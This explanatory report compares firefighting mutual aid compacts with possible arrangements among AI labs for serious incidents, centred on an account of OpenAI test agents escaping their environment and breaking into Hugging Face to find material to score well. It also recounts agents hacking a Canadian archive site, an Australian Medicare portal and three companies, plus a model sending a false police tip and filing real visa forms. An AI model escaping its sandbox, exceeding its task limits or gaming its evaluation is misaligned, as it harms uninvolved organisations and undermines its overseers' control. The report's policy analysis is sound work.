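# Mutual aid agreements for serious AI incidents, and what firefighting compacts can teach

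## What mutual aid compacts are, and why AI incidents raise the same problem

A mutual aid compact is an agreement, made before any emergency, under which fire services or the governments behind them help one another on fixed terms. The terms settle who may ask for help, who commands the borrowed crews, who is liable for any damage they do, and who pays. American states have had a compact for forest fires since 1949 and one for emergencies in general since 1996. A compact between states is also law, because the states ratify the text and Congress consents to it.

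AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, may now need similar agreements. A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system, or its theft or misuse, causes or threatens severe harm, and the affected organisation may need outside help. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best documented case so far. It is unclear whether the terms of firefighting compacts would still work for lending security engineers or computing power.

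The main reason to pool resources is that the group needs fewer in total. Suppose ten neighbouring fire services each need 20 engines on an ordinary day and 60 on the worst day of the decade. Without an agreement, they would have to buy 600 engines to be safe, and most would stand idle for years. With one, they can manage on 240, or 24 each. When one service has its worst day, the other nine each keep 20 engines and send four, and these 36 bring the service in need up to 60. This works only if the worst days fall on different dates. If two services have theirs at once, each ends up with only 40 of the 60 engines it needs, even after the other eight have sent their spares.

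The compacts follow this logic closely. The forest fire compact to which U.S. Congress (1949) consented requires each state to keep enough forces for "normal demands" within its borders and to lend whatever it can spare while still protecting itself. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104–321* (1996), the consent to the general compact, gives the reason: "few, if any, individual states have all the resources they may need".

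The other problem is time. A fire chief cannot negotiate an indemnity (a promise by one party to bear the legal claims made against another) while the fire is spreading. The party in trouble will promise almost anything, and the party with engines to spare has reason to wait for a better offer. Only a legislature can shield an out-of-state crew from lawsuits or give it the powers of a local one, so nobody at the scene can offer those terms. Maine's *Forest Commissioner's Report* from the late 1940s describes the proposed compact as a plan "whereby interstate and Provincial aid can be legally used" on fires, which suggests that the legal footing of a crew from New Hampshire or Québec had until then been doubtful.

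### Mutual aid and its neighbours

People often use "mutual aid" loosely for all the ways fire services get outside help. In the strict sense, it is help given on request between parties who could each be the one asking next time. The assisting party sends the requesting party what it can spare.

Under automatic aid, two neighbouring departments agree that the nearest engine goes to a fire on either side of their boundary, and the dispatcher sends it without waiting for a request or asking anyone's permission. This works for ordinary house fires when the departments train together and share a dispatch system, but it is poorly suited to a month-long emergency three states away, because no department wants half its fleet sent away without its consent.

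A paid contract also creates a duty to help, but only for the contractor, which sends crews or aircraft because the customer pays and never expects the customer's help at a fire of its own. Mutual aid differs in being reciprocal rather than in being unpaid, since assisting states under the American compacts can also recover their costs.

National governments usually send soldiers, ships or money that no neighbour has. This aid is not reciprocal, and the government that sends it may also exercise its own authority. In Maine in 1947, Coast Guard and Navy boats carried residents away from Bar Harbor after flames blocked the road to the mainland, and soldiers from a nearby airfield reinforced the local crews.

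### From the Maine fires to EMAC

Those fires produced the first American compact. The fullest account was written in 1948 by Austin Wilkins, who supervised forest fire control in Maine's organised towns at the time of the fires. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine later put it into the Congressional Record (Muskie, 1972, *The Northeastern Forest Fire Protection Compact*). In the week of 20 October, after more than three months of drought, about 50 small fires were burning, and the authorities considered all of them under control. On 23 October a gale blew all day. The fires eventually burned about 220,000 acres, destroyed or nearly destroyed nine communities and left 2,500 people homeless. Sixteen people died. Wilkins put the property loss at $30 million and the cost of fighting the fires at $500,000.

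Wilkins reported that Maine had "an abundance of manpower and equipment" but no organisation to handle fires on that scale. Under Maine law, each town was responsible for its own fires, and state wardens had only the authority that the town's selectmen gave them. Once a fire outgrew a town, nobody was in overall charge, and two days passed before the many agencies began to work under a single head. Meanwhile, more than 200 men with every conceivable tool converged on one ten-acre fire.

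This slightly complicates the usual case for compacts, which is that pooling resources cures a shortage. Maine lacked a clear chain of command, and an agreement with New Hampshire would not by itself have required a Maine selectman to take orders from a state warden. The compact that followed partly addresses this by requiring each member to draw up a statewide forest fire plan and fit it into a regional one. It also set up a standing commission to keep the regional plan current.

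Congress consented to the Northeastern Interstate Forest Fire Protection Compact on 25 June 1949. The six New England states and New York joined in 1949 and 1950, according to Wildfire Today (2013), and the compact became international when Québec and New Brunswick joined in 1969 and 1970. The Northeastern Forest Fire Protection Commission's *Overview of the Compact* now lists seven states and five provinces as full members, and New York City's fire department among the associate members.

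California took a different approach in 1950 with its Master Mutual Aid Agreement, which commits the state, its counties and its cities to help one another. The agreement covers only one state, so it didn't need consent from Congress, and it includes the local departments that own most of the fire engines. Elsewhere, groups of states copied the northeastern model, and regional forest fire compacts now cover the Middle Atlantic states, the Great Lakes and other parts of the country.

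The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, or EMAC, came out of the same tradition but covers all hazards, not just fire. Fire services are one of about a dozen kinds of help it lists, from law enforcement to mass care. Thirteen states had entered it when Congress gave its consent in October 1996. By EMAC's own count it now has 55 members: every state, the District of Columbia and four territories. The hazards in its first article include "technological hazard" and "man-made disaster", so a severe AI incident could plausibly qualify. But a company cannot activate EMAC, that is, bring its terms into force for a particular emergency. Only a state can do that, and only after its governor has declared an emergency.

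### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them score well. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday 11 July through Monday 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, counting the agents' earlier activity elsewhere.

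Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". By the time it published, the company had closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing its credentials. It had also called in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was.

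OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own network, which staff traced to the cyberattack tests. They saw no link with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been separately investigating the same incident, as OpenAI disclosed publicly on 21 July.

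| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own network |
| 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

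Accounts differ slightly on the first contact. Paganini's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting, dates the companies' first conversation about the breach to on or around 20 July, which is consistent with the other accounts if the customer enquiry of 17 July is left out. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters story without naming them. It has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The record for the week after the break-in consists largely of the two companies' own accounts and press reports. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis but asked the analysts to look only at 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

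Most of the outside help arrived after the emergency was over. OpenAI's statement of 21 July acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun containment when the two teams connected (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, whose experts worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in JFrog software that OpenAI ran in its test environment, and to check the repairs. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, provided the outside analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three people working at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

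Hugging Face coped alone with the July 2026 intrusion, and a compact would probably not have ended it any sooner. But a compact might have changed the following week, when each company held evidence the other needed and the only call between them was a customer enquiry. The closest parallel in Maine is perhaps the fire at Wakefield, New Hampshire, which jumped the state line and ran eight miles before it met another fire. Anyone could see which side that fire had come from, but with AI agents the origin may be the last thing responders learn. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points to an awkward result of this. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement about an intruder that turned out to belong to OpenAI, a company it would soon be working with.

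The speed is different too. The intrusion lasted about three days, mostly over a weekend. Two companies that began drafting terms on the Saturday would have struggled to sign an agreement before it ended.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists several more cases by October, including crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The research lab Transluce reported those attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September but could not confidently say whose agents they were.

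### What help might consist of

Fire services lend crews, engines and aircraft. The resources to lend in an AI incident are less settled, but events in July 2026 illustrate most of them.

| Kind of help | What it would be for | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Reconstructing what happened and what the intruder reached | Forensic specialists at Hugging Face; CrowdStrike at OpenAI |
| Security engineers | Closing flaws, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials | Mostly each company's own staff, with JFrog on its own software |
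| Model specialists | Finding out why a model acted as it did and whether it will do so again | METR and Redwood Research |
| Computing power | Analysing large volumes of records quickly, or replacing machines taken out of service | Hugging Face used its own |
| Access to models | Giving defenders an AI system able and permitted to do the work | OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted-access programme |

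Surge compute is computing power lent or reserved for an incident. It may seem the easiest resource to lend, since one rack of processors is much like another. It matters because defenders now use AI to analyze incidents. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it says would usually take days. It ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines after commercial models refused the work. A smaller victim might have had neither the machines nor the staff to do this.

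Model specialists are the hardest to fit into the firefighting pattern. A pump crew can start work at an unfamiliar fire with a hydrant and a street map, but someone investigating why a model misbehaved needs access to the model. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough independent investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. These are among the things a lab guards most closely, and the people best able to use them mostly work for its competitors. The lab may therefore have to expose more by accepting help than the assisting party does by sending it, a problem fire compacts never had to deal with.

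Any kind of help raises questions of liability, command, cost and credentialing, which means checking and recording that people are who they say they are and are qualified for the role. The northeastern compact of 1949 already dealt with the first three. EMAC added an article on professional licences, which raised the fourth.

In an AI incident, liability concerns who is responsible if a borrowed engineer shuts down a healthy system or exposes customers' data. Command concerns whose orders that engineer follows, which is harder to settle when the host is also the company whose model caused the incident. Credentialing has to cover trustworthiness as well as skill, because the helper may see a rival's secrets. Somebody can absorb the cost of three researchers for six days without much argument, but not the cost of several weeks on a large computing cluster.

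## What AI companies and governments have already agreed to do

AI companies and governments have made many arrangements for AI incidents since early 2025. Most specify who should be told about an incident, but few provide for anyone to help.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief in May 2026 that is useful for sorting these agreements. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that people tend to treat as one. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of knowledge about risks, in several directions, before any specific incident. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting the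 damage and recovering, all in real time.

Mutual aid is part of incident response. The Frontier Model Forum expects the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff to lead the response, with support from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. The outside support all comes from paid suppliers or public authorities. The Forum does not list engineers from rival labs, the closest equivalent to a neighbouring fire service.

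The Forum also warns against assuming that a duty to report creates any capacity to respond. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. An office that received a report on each escape would need a sizeable staff just to read the reports.

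### What companies tell one another

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks from their models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. They may share weaknesses in models (such as ways around safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. The recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For incident response, the list covers only improving plans in advance. The agreement does not entitle a member to help from another member's engineers.

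The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms. It gives no cases or figures, so it is hard to tell how candid the members have been. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can safely tell one another.

The agreement would have done little for Hugging Face in July 2026, because Hugging Face was not a member. Once OpenAI, which was a member, understood what its agents had done, it had an agreed route for warning five other large companies, but none for warning the company the agents had broken into. The Forum wants to admit more AI companies and explore sharing with governments. That would help somewhat, but an AI agent can attack any organisation with a server, and most of those will never join a group of AI developers.

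The limits on use look like a more promising model for mutual aid. A lab that lets a competitor's investigator examine its systems could insist on a similar rule that the findings be used only for defence.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would extend beyond the big labs. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, opened a draft for comment on 4 August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*). The proposal is backed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write the draft.

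Cybersecurity Dive reports that the proposal would give members 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The exchange would pass information to affected organisations, look for failures that recur across incidents and publish recommendations.

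These deadlines would not have changed what happened in July. If Hugging Face detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July, it would have had until Friday 17 July to report it, and it published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. OpenAI connected the two investigations on Monday 20 July, so it would have had until Friday 24 July, and it disclosed on Tuesday 21 July. Both companies would have met the deadlines and still have spent the week investigating the same incident separately.

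The exchange itself might have helped. A company can share details it would not publish, such as the names of servers an intruder used, with a confidential body, and somebody there could compare them with what other members had sent. But this works only if the right companies are members, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

Both did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

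- controls on its models during training and deployment, including against unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

All four concern the company's own operations. Mascellino reports only one joint undertaking, which is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Basu also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

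The external auditor could still be useful for mutual aid. Someone who already knows a lab's systems and has clearance to see them could start work on the first day of an incident, while an outsider would be waiting for access. But an auditor who approved the controls has a conflict of interest in investigating why they failed. A compact would probably have to let auditors help with containment and have someone else investigate the cause.

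Companies can also share information with the government voluntarily. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook, which imposes no duty on either side, describes what companies might share about attacks on AI systems and what the agency would do with that information.

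### What companies must report to governments

California's SB 53 is the most relevant law, partly because developers of the most capable models must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's fire mutual aid. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to notify whichever police or public safety authority suits the incident, which may not be the Office of Emergency Services.

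| Rule | Status | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53, imminent danger to life | In force | An appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
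| SAFE | Proposed and voluntary | The exchange | Four business days |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. SB 53 covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it only if death or injury results. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If thieves copied a lab's best model, the lab would therefore have nothing to report under this law until somebody was hurt. By then, the most useful days for outside help would have passed.

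Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. They say no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes either.

The EU's rule is broader on paper. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but Fischer and Presta explain that it is unclear whether it had to, because nobody died or was injured and the attack arguably did no serious harm to property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. Non-binding Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that the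 office then opened an investigation, but on 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations were still being planned.

There are therefore fewer binding duties to report incidents than the number of arrangements suggests. Companies have mostly disclosed incidents voluntarily, and often late. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

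Some of the delay in reporting comes from companies being slow to notice incidents rather than reluctant to disclose them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have sped up the report by a few days at most, because about two months passed before the company noticed.

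Companies also have reason to be guarded about what they report. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The Frontier Model Forum worries that members will share less through its own channel if sharing a finding can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. The same problem would be more serious for mutual aid, because a company that asks for help admits that something has gone wrong.

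In firefighting, a notice adds little unless engines follow it, but the most useful help OpenAI could have given Hugging Face in the week after the break-in was to say that the agents were OpenAI's. A duty to tell the affected party quickly may therefore provide a fair part of the benefit that a duty to help provides in other fields. Yet the California and EU statutes focus on notifying an authority, and SAFE's 72-hour rule protects a member's own customers.

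### The federal key practices

The US government's most detailed advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 16 October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the agencies also set up channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to them.

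The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near-miss is a case in which no such incident happens but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hugging Face break-in plainly counts as a control incident. So, it seems, does a case Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real one on a State Department website and over time filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Neither case clearly qualifies under SB 53's terms.

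A compact could use this definition to decide when its terms take effect, but the definition would need two changes. The first is to cover deliberate attacks. An action counts as instructed if it results from an adversary's hidden commands or from a back door built into the model, so the definition excludes such misuse. It also excludes the theft of a model by human hackers. A lab may need outside help most in these incidents.

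The NSA's press release (2026) is also inconsistent with the practices themselves. It describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, whereas the practices include incidents that never leave the company. Lawyers for a lab that did not want to send its staff could use that difference to argue that it need not.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The same event in July 2026 was therefore a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The practices are written mainly for the company at the source. Their recommendations include creating a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, which would have been a better place for Hugging Face to send its evidence than a customer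 service desk. But a victim can use the channel only after working out which company to contact. Transluce, for example, could not say whose agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada.

Two of the preparatory practices come closer to mutual aid. Companies should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, and work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. Neither practice commits anyone to lend staff, but people who have drilled together or already know a lab's systems would arrive and become useful much faster.

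People disagree about who these outsiders should be. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, for testing and incident response, when they could hire established incident response firms. The critics have a point about capacity, since three people working for six days is a small response to a break-in by hundreds of agents. But a conventional security firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network and may have little idea why a model broke in. A serious incident would need both network investigators and people who can explain the model's behavior, and there may not be enough of the latter outside the labs.

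### Who has undertaken to help

None of these arrangements is known to oblige one AI company to send another engineers, investigators or processors. The practice on affected parties comes closest, but it concerns what a company should do after its own agents have caused trouble, whereas a mutual aid compact covers help from parties that had nothing to do with the incident.

Governments have gone a little further. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how federal agencies and others work together after a major cyberattack. In the draft update that CISA (2025) released for comment, one of four lines of effort is "asset response", the federal term for technical help to the organisation under attack. A federal body's job therefore includes helping victims. However, the plan is a flexible structure for coordinating responders, and a company cannot use it to demand a team by a set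 date.

European cybersecurity law provides a firmer counterexample. Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, organisations in listed sectors, from energy to cloud computing, must report significant incidents to a national authority or response team. The same article requires the national team to provide technical support if the reporting organisation asks for it. This duty to help falls on a public body, though, and the directive does not cover AI labs as such or give response teams the expertise to examine a misbehaving model. Even so, it shows that legislators can add a duty to help to a reporting rule with little difficulty.

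California looks like the natural place to try the same thing with AI. Its Office of Emergency Services already moves fire engines between counties, and it houses the state's cybersecurity centre, which has an incident response team. SB 53 has the office receive reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary, but it doesn't use any of these response capabilities. The law could be amended to add a right to ask for help, but that right would require a list of people and computers that somebody was willing to lend, and putting the list together is harder than passing the amendment.

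A large lab can also pay a security firm to be on call, which covers most of the help it would need in an ordinary intrusion. This works less well for specialists in model behaviour, since few of them are for hire.

Fire compacts oblige a state to send only the help it can spare, but because they fix the terms in advance, a willing state can send a crew the same afternoon. AI companies have neither a duty to help each other nor agreed terms for doing so. OpenAI did help Hugging Face in July by admitting it to a programme of trusted access to its models, but it made that offer after the incident and on its own conditions.

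Stronger commitments may exist out of public view. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing the most capable models, but the government did not publish the framework. On 9 September, a coalition was still asking the president to do so, in a letter released by ARI (2026). A framework for reviewing models seems unlikely to include a promise to lend engineers, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

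The US federal government has meanwhile focused on getting companies to disclose incidents quickly. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any damage promptly. The task force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for labs to alert federal officials. Immediate disclosure would be faster than every deadline in the table, though it is not clear which law a company would break by being slow. Governments have a similar emphasis in their dealings with each other, which include a US–China channel for AI incidents and a promise in the Paris Call of November 2026 to share alerts.

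Several proposals would connect the alert to a response. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers make a "national security case" for a model before deploying it, a set of claims about why it is safe enough. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have at most 24 hours to notify a government agency, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The agency would also gain powers to obtain information for its investigation and to demand that other AI providers strengthen security.

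This solves the problem with SB 53's definition, because a stolen model would presumably count on the day of the theft. It also places a single agency at the centre, which is close to what Maine lacked in 1947. But it relies on command, since the agency can demand things of the other developers and none of them agrees to lend anything. The agency would probably have no one competent to send and would have to borrow people from the labs.

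*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for preparing emergency protocols in advance. It covers incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency system to advanced AI. That system has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery, but the concrete mechanisms for preventing and warning of AI incidents are still under development. The paper suggests filling the gap with the safety policies that AI labs already use, in which a lab tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and prepares stricter measures for each level of danger. Those policies could help responders judge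 when a model is a concern, but they would not provide the people needed to respond to an incident.

In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how to manage AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including new resources to help model developers prepare, and clearer coordination and responsibilities among the companies that develop, deploy and use AI systems.

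## How help is requested, refused and rationed

AI labs would need a procedure for requesting staff before they could lend them to one another. The *EMAC Operations Manual* (2023) sets out EMAC's detailed procedure. The manual comes from the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), the body of state emergency directors that administers the compact. The procedure would apply, for example, to an engine crew going from Oregon to a fire in California.

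### A request under EMAC

Much of the work of lending help is done before a fire starts. Oregon has to list what it could lend and decide how to lend it. NEMA asks each state to name at least three officials who can commit the state's money, so that one is always reachable. It also asks states to practise using the compact in at least two exercises a year. Many of Oregon's engines belong to cities and fire districts, so the state also needs a law or contract that lets it send them. Local departments can describe a team in advance, including its equipment and likely cost.

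When a fire needs more resources than California has, the governor makes the emergency declaration that the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) requires. Officials can open the event in EMAC's online system before the declaration.

California then posts a request. Under the compact, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact*, a request must describe the kind of service needed, the number of people and the equipment, how long they will be away, and where and when they should report. California can send it to every member or only to a few. Oregon's emergency agency asks local departments whether they are willing to go, then makes an offer with dates and estimated costs. California accepts or declines the offer.

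The two states record the deal in a Resource Support Agreement, which binds them once both have signed. If there is no time for that, their representatives can make a binding oral agreement, but the states must complete the written one within 30 days. A crew that sets off without any agreement gets no repayment, which should discourage crowds like those at the Maine fires of 1947.

On arrival, the crew shows its mission order and credentials, ideally at a reception centre where it also gets a briefing and a badge. The mission has a fixed end date and task list. If California wants the crew for another week, the states amend the agreement. Before the crew drives home, California acknowledges any damage to the crew's equipment, and Oregon later claims its costs.

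### California's shorter route

Inside California, a fire chief who needs more engines asks a coordinator for the county area. If the county cannot supply enough, its coordinator asks one of six regional coordinators, who can ask the state. Nobody waits for the governor or signs a new agreement for each crew, because the parties have already accepted the terms. *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2019), a National Governors Association training session, places EMAC after these steps: requests go from city to county to state, and the state then chooses among EMAC, federal help, private firms and other sources.

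Fire crews can request help within an hour of a fire starting. The Eaton fire, which destroyed much of Altadena, started at about 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025. By 7:07 p.m. crews had asked for ten strike teams (each with five engines and a leader) and 20 more engines, according to radio traffic reviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *12 hours of fire that decimated Altadena* (2025).

Leaders of the Los Angeles city fire department acted even faster. The department's internal review of the other major fire that day, *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025), records that they contacted neighbouring services before the winds arrived. During the fire, the department got help from Ventura County, Orange County, Torrance and the state fire agency before it had to file formal requests.

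Help from other states takes longer. The Northern California fires of 2017 broke out on the night of 8 October. On 11 October, 170 engines from Oregon, Nevada, Washington and Arizona were still on the road, according to a bulletin from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), *Fire Situation Update From Cal OES*, in The Pine Tree. The delay was probably due more to distance than to paperwork.

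In an AI incident, an investigator can read another company's server records remotely, if that company allows it, and companies can share computing power without moving equipment. NEMA already accepts that states can carry out some missions remotely, such as mapping and weather forecasting. When no one has to travel, paperwork causes most of the delay. An AI compact should therefore copy California's standing terms, so that two companies' lawyers don't have to sign a new agreement for each mission.

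### The right to say no

The duty to help under EMAC is quite weak. A state that receives a request "shall" make its resources available, but it may withhold whatever it needs for "reasonable protection" at home. The compact does not define "reasonable" or name anyone to judge it. In practice, a state answers yes or no in the online system and can withdraw an offer if it finds it can no longer help.

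It would be hard to make the duty to send help stronger. If a governor sent engines away and then lost a town, saying that the compact required it would do little to defend the decision. Lending also leaves the lender short-staffed, even when there is no fire at home. KTVU's *1 Palo Alto fire crew returns, another heads out* describes a California department that had been without four firefighters for 15 days, while colleagues worked extra shifts to cover for them. A chief deciding whether to send another crew told the station, "My heart says send more", but wanted to check staffing first.

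AI labs would insist on the same right to refuse, and could abuse it more easily, because outsiders can count the engines in a fire station but can't easily tell whether a lab's security team is too busy to spare two people. A compact could at least set a deadline for answering. Even a refusal is useful if it comes within the hour, because the requesting party can then ask someone else.

### When there are not enough engines

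American fire agencies use preparedness levels from 1 to 5 to rate the strain on their resources. The level rises as fires grow and fewer crews remain free. Near the top of the scale, coordinators have to rank the fires and decide which will wait for help.

Northern California was at level 4 on 17 October 2017. A national situation report from that day, hosted by the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, lists 1,181 engines working on active fires nationwide, 1,113 of them in Northern California. But help on that scale came more than a week after the fires began. In *Wine Country fires show mutual aid inadequacies*, Palomino and Veklerov use records they obtained for the San Francisco Chronicle to show how little of it came on the first night.

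| Fire | Requested | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Napa and Sonoma counties, October 2017 | 305 engines | 130 sent in the first 12 hours |
| Mendocino County, October 2017 | 15 engines | None sent on the first day |
| Eaton, January 2025 | 10 strike teams (50 engines) and 20 more engines | Four teams on their way after about two hours, six still on order |

These were extreme nights, but California had been struggling to fill requests for some time. Even before the worst fires, its unfilled mutual aid requests rose from 134 in 2012 to 3,029 in 2016, according to *Getting ready before a major wildland fire*, a Press Democrat editorial from one of the areas that burned. The rise is too large to ignore, but the editorial doesn't give the total number of requests, so it may partly reflect chiefs asking more often.

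Help usually runs short because several fires are burning at once. In November 2018 the Woolsey fire reached Malibu while other fires were burning in Ventura County and destroying the town of Paradise. FireRescue1, a fire service news site, quotes the official report on Woolsey, which blamed "a complete exhaustion of California's limited firefighting resources".

In January 2025, the Palisades fire had been burning for almost eight hours when the Eaton fire started, and dispatchers sent crews bound for Palisades to Eaton instead. Shortly before 1 a.m., an operator told one Eaton crew that it "won't be getting any more resources". The Los Angeles Fire Department found that the two fires competed for similar resources for days. Ten smaller fires drew on the same pool of people and equipment, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Southern California Fires findings raise hard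 questions on urban preparedness*.

California did find more engines, and it had enough within a day. KMJ's *By the numbers*, a summary of the state's figures, lists 260 engines sent through California's system and another 160 promised by five states through EMAC. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025), which announces an independent review for the governor, reports that both fires had sufficient resources by the morning of 8 January. By then the Eaton fire had mostly reached the limits of its spread through the town, which burned in 12 hours.

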